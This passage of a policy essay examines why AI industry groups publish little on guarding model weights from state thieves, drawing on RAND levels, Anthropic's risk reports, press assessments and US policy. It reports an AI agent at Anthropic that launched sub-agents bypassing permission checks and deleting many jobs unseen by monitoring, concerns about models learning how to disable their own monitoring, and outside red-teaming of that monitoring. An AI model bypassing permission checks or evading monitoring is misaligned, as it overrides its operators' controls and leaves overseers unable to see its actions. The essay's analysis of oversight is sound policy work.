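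A simple calculation shows why a developer could safely disclose such a limit. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte and the enclave can send out 100 kilobytes a second (both figures are invented). Copying the model would take

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{10^{5}\ \text{bytes per second}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or nearly four months, even for an intruder who had the whole link to himself and could hide the traffic all that time. Knowing the limit in advance doesn't make the copying any faster.

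Thiergart and colleagues borrow their building rules from those that US intelligence agencies follow for rooms where they handle secrets. The perimeter must have no gaps, and no windows except those that safety codes require. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and the draft also requires two authorised people to be present at all times. The agencies' rules are public, including the requirement that guards respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is in the open and within fifteen if it is locked away. The government still classifies some related details, such as certain limits on electromagnetic leakage. But if it can publish the building standards for its own secret rooms, an industry group can probably publish standards for protecting model weights.

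The draft also names weaknesses. The memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the host computer's main processor, and chipmakers' commercial security designs don't cover physical attacks. No available method reliably detects malicious material that a sophisticated attacker has put in training data. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough to keep out foreign spies, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state.

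An intelligence service might find this list useful, though it would presumably know most of it already. The Task Force still had a practical reason to publish it. Chipmakers take years to develop new security features, and secure buildings also need long planning, so developers have to tell suppliers early what they want. The case for secrecy leaves out the delay that withholding the list could cause.

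RAND has also published designs meant to stop states. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that only run finished models. They would use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. RAND thinks a developer could build one with proven technology, but fixed software and limited connections would make it unsuitable for most customers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers the research knowledge behind models, which is harder to protect than a file because employees remember it. For the upper levels of protection, RAND considers isolated sites and restrictions on staff travel and remote work.

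### Designs and configurations

Security engineers usually distinguish the design of a defence from its configuration. The design is the parts and how they fit together. The configuration is how one organisation has set them up, including the names of the people in charge, software versions, alarm thresholds and unfixed faults. In the nineteenth century the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A company can replace a key quickly but may need years to replace a design, so it shouldn't depend on the design staying secret. Publishing the design also lets outsiders find mistakes in it.

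Many entries in NIST's catalogue contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. The entry on two-person approval, for example, lets the organisation choose which commands need it. A standard for weights can likewise fill in some of the blanks publicly and leave the rest to each developer. Thiergart and colleagues specify interlocking doors at every entrance and exit of a secure area, but they let developers choose which commands need two people. They put the thresholds for investigating staff in a separate document on sensitivity levels. A technology forum user called luiscosio, who co-wrote the draft, says that the Task Force has published that document too.

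Anthropic took a similar approach in October 2024, when it listed 17 security measures that it had in place or planned. The list is still on the company's safety policy page (Anthropic, 2026), where the company explains that it kept the descriptions general so that it could be open "without compromising our defenses". Even so, it disclosed that the measures included fake model weights as bait for intruders and regular sweeps of its offices for listening devices.

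The table applies this division to several defences from the list and the draft. The right-hand column gives plausible examples, not any company's actual arrangements.

| Defence | Design a guide could publish | Configuration a developer would keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Nobody can read the weights alone | Who the approvers are, and what happens when one is away |
| Limit on outgoing data | Hardware caps the rate | Which connections don't have a cap yet |
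| Decoys | Store fake weights and watch who opens them | Where the fakes are |
| Monitoring of staff | Closer checks on people with more access | What behaviour sets off an alert |
| Sweeps for listening devices | Sweep regularly and after specific threats | Dates and rooms |

The distinction works less well when very few organisations use a design. A paper by the Frontier Model Forum on how its members isolate weights would describe six companies, and readers might guess which company had contributed what. The Forum could avoid this by recommending a design that no member had fully built, as the Task Force has done.

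### What Anthropic redacts

Anthropic's risk reports, which assess the danger from its own models, show how one developer applies the distinction to its defences. Anthropic said it redacted passages in its April 2026 report because some would make misuse easier and others would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. In the contents list of its February 2026 report, Anthropic removed even the title of one appendix. The next appendix, on the security of model weights, has an overview and a section on notable controls.

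The August report also has an appendix on weight security. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, it lists ten controls:

- limits on outgoing data
- approval by two people for access to weights
- a list of permitted programs
- hardware security keys
- authorisation of individual devices
- restrictions on where cloud storage can be
- hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts
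- separation of networks
- central monitoring for unusual activity
- a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations

The blogger reports that Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls and redacted the caveats without identifying the six. If so, an attacker learns that most of the controls have some limitation but not which ones. That protects the configuration but makes the list much less useful to anyone judging the defences, because a redacted caveat could be trivial or could mean that a control covers only part of the company's systems.

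The same commentary describes a newer reason for secrecy. Anthropic monitors how its models behave inside the company, and it omitted the simplest ways to disable this monitoring from the public report to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Publishing details of weight protection could raise the same concern, since a future model might read about the weak points in the systems that contain it.

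Readers of a redacted report usually can't tell whether a removed passage would help a thief or only a competitor, so it matters who sees the full text. Anthropic showed METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, every passage redacted from its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR also received non-public material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which publicly concluded that the section did not adequately support its own conclusion. The review was about automated research, not weights, but it shows that an outsider can read confidential evidence and still publish a critical verdict.

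This check depends on the developer's cooperation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. That report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), lists "redaction scope and transparency" among the changes since the previous one, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on publication and redactions. A consortium could adopt a similar arrangement, with a public list of measures, a confidential annex and an independent reader.

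### Antitrust and export-control law

Rivals who want to compare defences privately must also consider antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. An exchange of business plans can count against them, and two developers discussing how they guard weights might easily reveal how much they spend, where they plan to build data centres or when a new model is due. In a 2014 policy statement, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, partly because such information is technical, unlike prices or business plans. Agreeing on a minimum standard and enforcing it is riskier, because if developers jointly refused to rent computers from cloud companies that fell short, those companies could complain of a boycott.

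Export-control law restricts the transfer of certain technology to foreigners, and in the United States this can include telling a foreign employee about it inside the country. A developer might therefore need a licence to share the technical details of a controlled system with a competitor's engineers if some of them are foreign nationals. This issue would come up often because AI companies employ many researchers from abroad.

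One priority in Meserole's June 2026 testimony was clear guidance on what firms may share under antitrust and export-control law. He also wanted clarity about when information that companies voluntarily give to government agencies might become public. A developer that reports a weakness to an agency in confidence needs to know whether a journalist could later obtain the report. In a footnote he wrote that guidance on distillation "would be especially valuable", but he did not single out weight theft. He preferred strengthening existing channels, including the Forum's private agreement and developers' links with the US government, to creating new ones.

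These legal doubts may well limit what the Forum's members tell each other, but they don't explain why consortia publish so little. US export controls generally don't apply to freely available information, and competitors are less likely to be suspected of collusion over a public paper than over a private briefing. A firm worried about either law would usually be safer publishing general guidance than sharing it in confidence.

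### Missing details and missing baselines

Sensitivity explains the lack of published detail well. No developer should publish its alarm thresholds or a list of unfinished security work. The same applies to security assessments of individual companies, such as those behind the Financial Times report on OpenAI and Anthropic that Daily Sabah carried. Sensitivity also explains why the Forum has a private channel and why the SL5 Task Force developed its draft in closed groups.

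Sensitivity does much less to explain why there is no baseline, a minimum set of measures that developers agree to adopt. Other dangerous industries have one. RAND studied how governments enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors to draw lessons for AI. Nuclear plants have at least as much reason for secrecy as AI companies, but the rules they must meet are largely public, even though their individual security plans are not.

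In June 2026, *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and hidden loyalties in models, still urged NIST to develop voluntary security standards for frontier developers. It proposes three levels, the upper two meant to defend against state attackers. The Task Force's draft, published that March, and RAND's SL3 list, published in August, make such a standard easier to write, but neither is binding on developers.

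A baseline can exist without being published. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for evaluating the cyber risks of new models, and does not plan to publish the details. The columnist concedes to critics that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, but replies that the field is so young that it has little method to hide, and that knowledge of offensive capabilities may be worth keeping private. The framework covers how dangerous models are, not how well developers guard them, but officials and companies could share a confidential standard for protecting weights in the same way.

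A body can keep its guidance confidential and still disclose that the guidance exists, as Anthropic does when it leaves a redacted appendix in its contents list. The Forum has said that it planned to circulate material too sensitive to release. CoSAI's published lists of workstreams and working groups include no such work on weights. This is slight evidence that CoSAI has not done any in private, but a consortium may prefer not to advertise a subject that interests spies. The SL5 Task Force worked on its draft for several months before publishing it, so anyone searching for an industry standard against state attackers at the end of 2025 would not have found it, although security staff from leading developers were already helping to write it.

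## What developers and outside assessors say about present defences

The SL5 Task Force's draft describes defences that developers could build, but whether consortia have an established practice to write down depends on what developers have already built. The public evidence of this is the developers' own policies and risk reports, plus a newspaper story about two developers. Most of it concerns Anthropic, whose risk reports include an appendix on weight security.

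### The attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic grades its safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL), its own scale, which doesn't correspond to RAND's. Since May 2025 it has kept its more capable models under ASL-3, which has one standard for limiting misuse by customers and another for protecting the weights. In the policy it adopted that month, Anthropic said it would judge the weight-protection standard by whether the company was "highly protected against non-state attackers".

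A footnote to the announcement, reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering, excludes sophisticated insiders and states that use novel attack chains from the standard. An attack chain is the series of steps an intruder takes to reach a target. Anthropic's standard is supposed to stop a state group that tricks an employee into revealing a password and then exploits a flaw the software's maker has already announced, but it doesn't cover an attack by the same group that uses a zero-day, a flaw the maker doesn't know about. The policy also excluded roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources that could mount such attacks.

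The exclusion of insiders became broader in May 2025. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It gave a reason for the change for each of the two dangers that the standard was meant to address. The first danger was that people with little training might use a model to make weapons. It argued that this danger grows with the number of people who can use an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that works on every question would reach far more of them than a theft would. The second was that AI systems might sabotage the company's own research, which doesn't require theft.

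These reasons are sound for the dangers Anthropic had in mind, but neither danger is espionage. An intelligence service that stole a model would more likely use it to break into other countries' networks. According to the security blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, offensive hacking is not one of the four threats in Anthropic's policy, although it influenced more of Anthropic's report than any other subject. The policy therefore gives state theft less attention than its likely harm justifies, partly because of how Anthropic chose its categories.

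Because of the insider exclusion, a developer could fully meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of RAND's SL3, which is meant to withstand an insider with sensitive access.

### What Anthropic recommends for the whole industry

In its earlier policies, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards whenever a model crossed a set level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's explanation of its February 2026 rewrite, calls these "if-then" commitments. Version 3 replaced them with two lists, one of things Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and one of things it thinks every frontier developer should do. Version 3.4, from July 2026, keeps that division and says the following about weight theft.

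| When models can… | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Show that individuals and small teams gain little from misuse or theft; guard against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise policymakers | Security roughly at SL4 |
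| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Run ambitious security research projects; log all critical AI development work and search the logs with AI | Security roughly at SL4; protection against malicious insiders with the highest access |

The gap between the columns is widest for state attackers. Anthropic thinks the industry will need SL4 but does not promise to reach it. For automated research, it wants controls that would stop a chief executive from evading the company's rules on using its models, but it does not claim that ASL-3 would stop a sophisticated insider of any rank.

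Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If it paused to build defences while its rivals carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives another reason for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very burdensome measures or a pause. Learn Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which paraphrases the company's explanation, adds that the highest security requirements looked impossible for one company to meet, and cites RAND's 2024 study in support.

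The collective action argument is strongest when a state would settle for any frontier model, and weaker for a developer whose model is clearly the best. The argument could be right even though it is convenient for a company that would rather not slow down.

Version 3 includes some commitments that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant rivals can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. Neither condition seems to hold now, since several developers are close together and none is known to have reached SL4. Anthropic will also make a serious effort to match any single significant improvement by a competitor that it could copy at similar cost, but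 it will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

Anthropic would have to know how good its rivals' protection is in order to match it, but rivals keep that information confidential. A consortium could help by letting members show one another evidence in private. Anthropic says it will promote its industry-wide recommendations partly through "advocacy through industry groups", and it co-founded both CoSAI and the Frontier Model Forum. Neither group has published guidance for SL4 since.

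Other developers have made similar arguments. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended security levels for the whole field, based on RAND's, and warned that one company's measures would do much less good unless others adopted them too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required strong security controls for models that OpenAI rated "High" in a dangerous capability. It also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change and kept its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

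Three leading developers have thus said publicly that the right level of protection depends partly on their competitors. The Forum, to which all three belong, is a natural place to agree on a common level.

### What the August 2026 Risk Report admits

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's second, came out on 14 August. In its appendix on weight security, Anthropic says its ASL-3 protections are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They still do not cover sophisticated insiders or states with novel zero-day chains, and Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the bar for stopping those attackers.

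Anthropic gives three reasons why the problem is likely to get harder:

- Developers keep adding computing capacity from different suppliers, some of which have weaker security than others, and each addition gives attackers another place to try.
- Models' abilities improve faster than defences do, so attackers gain skill faster than developers can respond.
- Closing other routes to a model makes theft more attractive.

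Success against distillation would make weight protection more urgent. A Chinese laboratory that can cheaply copy Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts has less reason to steal the weights. If Anthropic and its rivals detect those accounts, check customers' identities and hide more of their models' reasoning, the laboratory's next best option may be to send an intruder or bribe an engineer. Developers that work together against distillation therefore have a reason to work together on protecting weights.

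Anthropic's admission about its own defences deserves considerable trust, since a company gains little by telling customers and spies that a state could probably steal its model weights. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, came to think better of Anthropic's risk reports because they disclosed alarming things the company could have kept to itself, though he made this conditional on Anthropic not leaving out the worst.

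Anthropic's claim that nobody else meets the bar is weaker evidence, because Anthropic doesn't inspect Google's or Microsoft's security and the claim makes the company's own shortfall look normal. The claim is still plausible, because RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and no developer has publicly claimed to have reached SL4. But a large cloud company might protect some of its models better than Anthropic knows.

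Candid reports can also be wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from its models' help with known weapons as "very low but not negligible". The rating was presumably sincere, but it relied on filters meant to block such help, which had been off for some of Anthropic's contractors since May 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have caught. Anthropic closed the gap in April 2026 after discovering it, and in August revised its view of the earlier risk.

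An incident with an AI agent at Anthropic bears more directly on weight theft. An employee gave the agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring of AI use covered neither the employee nor the agents, and the company found out only because the jobs had disappeared. If the agent had read files instead, it would have left a much less obvious trace, though other controls, such as limits on outgoing data, might still have stopped the files from leaving. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked this way around the permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters.

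Anthropic has let outsiders test part of this system. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring of AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. A determined thief of weights would also face other controls that this exercise did not test. Still, it shows how much a few weeks of outside testing can add to a company's account of its own defences.

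### The Financial Times report

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah, the story cited security assessments and two unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify it.

The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has studied how the companies handle security. She said they were "not even fully" at SL3, which was itself far below what they would need against a state like China. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that, according to Rosen, stronger protection would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and give fewer employees access.

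All of these would slow research. Suppose, for illustration, that a team wants to try 50 small changes to a model in a week. With ordinary access, researchers can run each test from their own desks as soon as they think of it. If the weights stay on an isolated network, they may have to go to a particular room, get a colleague's approval to bring in new code, and wait for someone to check the results before taking them out. If that adds two hours to each test, the team loses 100 working hours a week. According to udn's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, Rosen said that such restrictions would make a developer less competitive, slow its work and have a real economic cost. Other experts told the newspaper that weak security reflected financial costs, the wish to stay competitive and a lack of government involvement.

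Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, it also accepted that it needs to invest more against advanced state attackers. OpenAI replied that the security of its models is a core priority, and that it has several layers of protection and uses AI in them. In the replies these outlets report, neither company gives a RAND level.

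Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports a sharper objection from Anthropic, that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The accounts in Daily Sabah and Hindustan Times don't include this objection, so it needs confirmation. If it is true, the assessors would have had to rely on public documents, interviews and whatever the companies chose to tell them. They could have missed good defences that Anthropic doesn't disclose, or credited it with measures that it has documented but barely implemented.

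The alarm was greater because two days earlier the National Security Agency had warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened widely used encryption. Those discoveries are research results, which a spy could steal without accessing the weights, so a RAND level for weight protection is a poor guide to how safe the discoveries are.

### How much the evidence can bear

The evidence is fairly consistent. Anthropic says it protects its weights against criminals and corporate spies but doesn't claim to stop sophisticated insiders or the best state attackers. A company that matched this description would be at or a little below SL3, which is where both the newspaper's sources and Rosen put it.

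They aren't fully independent, however. Rosen and the newspaper's sources could have read Anthropic's August report, and anyone who assessed the company from outside would probably have started with it. The sources' motives are also unknown. A low rating would benefit someone who wants tighter regulation or wants the government to pay for better security.

A single level also hides which measures a company lacks and how many. A developer might have excellent controls on who can read its weights and poor ones on the contractors who maintain its buildings. RAND's levels each require a whole set of measures, so an otherwise strong company missing one measure might get the same description, "just below" SL3, as a company missing dozens. The press accounts don't identify the missing measures.

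OpenAI's position is harder to judge than Anthropic's, because the only evidence is the newspaper's report, Rosen's remarks and the company's general reply. The story has no ratings for the Forum's four other members. No outside audit of any frontier developer's weight security is public, though one would be the best way to settle the matter. An auditor with access could publish a security level and keep the weaknesses confidential. Developers could also ask a consortium to choose the auditors and agree on a common test, so that one company's SL3 meant the same as another's.

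Despite these weaknesses, it is fairly safe to conclude that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reached SL4, which is the point that matters for the consortia. Nobody involved, including the companies, claims that either has. It is less certain how much of SL3 they have achieved, but Anthropic at least has achieved a good deal of it.

### Writing down what nobody has done

The lack-of-practice explanation assumes that consortia mostly record what their members already do. CoSAI's signing paper followed this pattern, because publishers were already signing models with an existing specification. No member seems to have a complete working SL4 system to describe, so any guidance on SL4 would be a proposal, and members might reasonably hesitate to endorse defences they had never tested.

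This explains the silence at SL4 and SL5 well but not completely, because a practice can be missing for two reasons. Some SL5 measures need technology that nobody had developed when RAND wrote, and firms can't be blamed for not using it. But isolated networks, fewer people with access and closer checks on suppliers are familiar from military and intelligence work. Rosen and the other experts say developers have avoided the full versions mainly because they would slow research. To that extent, the practice is missing because of the companies' incentives.

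A group can also write guidance ahead of practice, as the SL5 Task Force did. Anthropic may be an obstacle to checklist guidance, since in version 3 it stopped listing controls for future capability levels. It found such lists "overly rigid" and now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make, and against which attackers. A consortium could adapt by publishing an agreed set of attackers and the evidence a developer should provide for each.

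### The test at SL3

Developers have had SL3 practices to document for some time. In October 2024, three months after CoSAI's launch, Anthropic published its list of 17 security measures for ASL-3, many of them already in place. No engineer would have standing access to the weights. Anyone who needed them would have to give a reason, confirm the request on a physical security device and get another employee's approval. They would then receive temporary access with only the permissions needed for the job. Researchers would do most of their work with tools that didn't expose the weights, and automatic alerts would flag unusual access.

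Anthropic also planned to hire outside testers to simulate theft by insiders and attacks through the software supply chain, and to require provenance records for software packages under frameworks such as SLSA. It said it hoped to contribute to discussion of best practices. Anthropic was a founding member of CoSAI, and its plans in effect gave the group a first draft of those practices, which CoSAI could check against RAND's public benchmarks. CoSAI developed the part about provenance at length but did very little with the rest.

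CoSAI's members could have built on Anthropic's measures and added their own experience, even if a single company's plan isn't a shared practice. CoSAI has built on one company's work before. Its Risk Map draws on Google's framework, and Project CodeGuard came from Cisco.

Weight protection may also have been too new for consortia to write guidance on. Anthropic first put a model under ASL-3 in May 2025, and if the newspaper is right, both companies were still short of full SL3 at the end of 2026. Yet CoSAI published its first guide to connecting agents with outside tools in January 2026, when companies were still learning how to do this safely, and issued a second version that September. It could have done the same for weight protection, revising its advice as members learned more.

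The Frontier Model Forum's record fits the explanation better. Its 2024 brief recommended encryption, approval by two administrators for critical tasks and a programme against insider threats, which its members probably already had in common. But if the Forum's guidance simply followed practice, it should have grown as practice did. By August 2026 Anthropic was limiting how fast data could leave its systems. The Forum's brief does not include this measure, and RAND requires it, in a hardware-enforced form, only at SL4. The Forum's public list through July 2026 includes no updated brief on weights.

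Lack of practice therefore explains little of the silence on SL3, although it may explain why the Forum's first brief was so basic. Members may still have had good reasons to stop there, such as thinking that NIST's catalogue and RAND's benchmarks were enough, or that they would learn more from private discussions than from another public paper. RAND's detailed SL3 list has since made a general guide from CoSAI less necessary, but it can't replace advice from people who run these controls every day, for example on how to give hundreds of researchers useful tools without letting them copy the model.

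Anthropic's security research projects may soon provide a similar test for the higher levels. The company said in April 2026 that it had launched the projects to find ways of stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, and that it had set more detailed goals for them. If they succeed, at least one member of both CoSAI and the Forum will have methods to describe. Anthropic has given its rivals' weak defences as a reason for not committing itself to SL4, and it would then have to decide whether to share the results with those rivals.

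## What governments have taken on

Developers that admit they can't stop the best state attackers could reasonably say that catching spies is a government's job. If that is why consortia say little about weight theft, there should be a document that assigns the task to a government, an agency that does it, and companies that rely on that agency. The American record matters most because American companies own most of the models a foreign state would want to steal.

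### From company promises to the 2024 memorandum

At first, the companies took on the protection of model weights themselves. In July 2023 seven of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the Biden White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights and limit access to staff who needed it for their work. Sixteen companies made a similar promise to the British and South Korean governments in Seoul in May 2024, two months before several of them founded CoSAI. The companies didn't leave defense against states to governments, though they also didn't promise that their safeguards would withstand a state.

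Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, developers of the most powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department who held the weights and what physical and digital measures protected them. The order did not require developers to improve those measures. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. He later restored some of its tasks in his own order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

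Biden's October 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI* came closer to dividing the work between government and companies. According to the administration's summary, it made foreign operations against American AI companies a top priority for intelligence collection and directed agencies to give developers timely warnings about hacking and espionage. The government would share what only it knew, and the companies would act on it. They would still have needed guidance on how to respond, which a consortium could have written.

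In January 2025 the Biden administration also issued an export rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries and set security standards for storing them abroad. That May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The memorandum stayed in place until Trump replaced it in June 2026, so on paper developers had a federal promise of warnings for about 19 months, which covers most of CoSAI's publishing history.

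### The Action Plan and the defence act

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 concentrated on faster innovation, new infrastructure and international competition. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) notes the plan's stated goal of removing "red tape and onerous regulation". In a short passage on protecting American AI, the administration told the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, to work with leading developers. The agencies were to help the private sector protect itself against hackers, insiders and other threats, so companies remained responsible for their own security. The passage sets no deadline and doesn't specify how strong an attacker the companies should be able to stop.

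Other parts of the plan concern the government's own use of AI. Officials were to write standards for high-security data centres that would serve the military and intelligence agencies. They were also to produce an intelligence community standard on AI assurance, according to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025). Assurance is mostly about whether a system behaves as its user expects, not whether someone has copied it.

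Congress went further in December 2025 with the defence authorisation act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on defending AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries", the clearest assignment of the subject in American law. The director must identify weaknesses specific to advanced AI, work out which parts of the supply chain or development process would most help a hostile state, and set out ways to prevent, detect and recover from its attacks.

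However, Congress required the NSA to write guidance but not to defend developers. It set no deadline, and companies can choose whether to help and whether to follow the guidance. The NSA must release the guidance but can do so in classified form, to whichever agencies, researchers and companies it thinks appropriate. A developer could therefore receive good advice that outsiders never see and that a consortium working in public couldn't use.

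A binding requirement in the same act, US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires and to make its contractors follow it. The framework covers theft, insider threats and supply chains, and the definition of a protected system explicitly includes model weights. The top level of protection, for the most capable systems, must be similar to that of the government's own national security systems.

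Section 1513 applies to a developer only through its contracts. If a developer sells the Pentagon a special version of its model and keeps a stronger one for its own research, the Pentagon's rules would cover the special version but might not cover the stronger one, which a spy would prefer. A developer without a contract has no duty under the section. This could matter for Anthropic, which the Defense Department has been trying in court to designate a "supply chain risk", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

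Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of better security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. It set no deadline for finishing the framework but required a status report to the defence committees within 180 days, by mid-June 2026.

### The order and memorandum of June 2026

Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), makes it US policy to protect American ingenuity and intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". None of its instructions to agencies is about guarding a developer's model weights. They cover the cyber defence of government networks, a clearinghouse for software flaws, prosecutions of criminals who use AI, and a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine new models before release.

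The memorandum of 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is more relevant. In it Trump rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum and told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, which ended on 3 October. The aim is to help secure the country's most advanced AI, including against distillation. The partnerships may include:

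- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems
- help with vetting staff
- joint research into defences that companies can't develop alone
- better physical and digital security for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

This is close to the help RAND thought a company would need to reach SL5, and it covers several subjects CoSAI's papers leave out. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described the memo as a directive to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. But agencies "may" offer each kind of help and companies may decline it, so the partnerships could range from a few briefings to years of joint work.

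The NSA offers defence contractors free security services, and the Pentagon requires many of them to meet cybersecurity standards. Trump offered frontier developers similar support without a matching requirement. The memorandum's call for baseline AI security practices applies to the military and intelligence agencies, not to the developers.

Trump also changed Biden's priority for intelligence collection, telling the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. Agencies can still collect intelligence on attempts to steal from American developers, and the offer to share threat intelligence implies that they will. Trump ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters, which may cover this collection in more detail.

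### Secret tests and a public accord

Under the June order, developers may give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government must protect the model with suitable confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk measures. The details are in a framework that the White House has kept confidential. Officials went through it with several developers in early August, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). It was still secret on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release it.

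One reported detail does concern weights. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), developers must keep a submitted model in a high-security environment during the review, log access in detail, and limit their own employees' use of it. If this is right, the government is asking companies to follow for a month some of the restrictions that RAND wants in place all the time. Nothing in these reports suggests that the restrictions outlast the review, although the weights can still be stolen after the model goes on sale.

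The tests could also create a new target, because gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems may attract attackers, the Congressional Research Service warns. The NSA has a leading role in the testing and wants access to "all" AI models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The benefit of the tests depends on how officials get access. If they only send questions to a model on the developer's own machines, there is no extra copy to steal, but a copy on government computers would also need guarding.

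The US government has acted forcefully to control who uses AI models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The think tank calls this a de facto licensing system. Officials had strong leverage over developers that summer, and public accounts describe them using it to control model releases, with no sign that they demanded better protection of the weights.

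The White House accord of 29 September followed the same pattern. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary agreement, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

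The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and to prevent the models from hacking other people's systems. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee would check these controls. All four layers concern harm that a model might do, whereas theft harms the developer's own systems. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) don't mention stolen weights or foreign spies. Microsoft and Amazon, which store other developers' weights in their clouds, didn't sign.

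The signatories will also meet to agree on standards and best practices, and they accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law. They could use those meetings to set a minimum standard for protecting model weights. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, so any such standard would depend on the companies' willingness to follow it.

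### What the agencies have published

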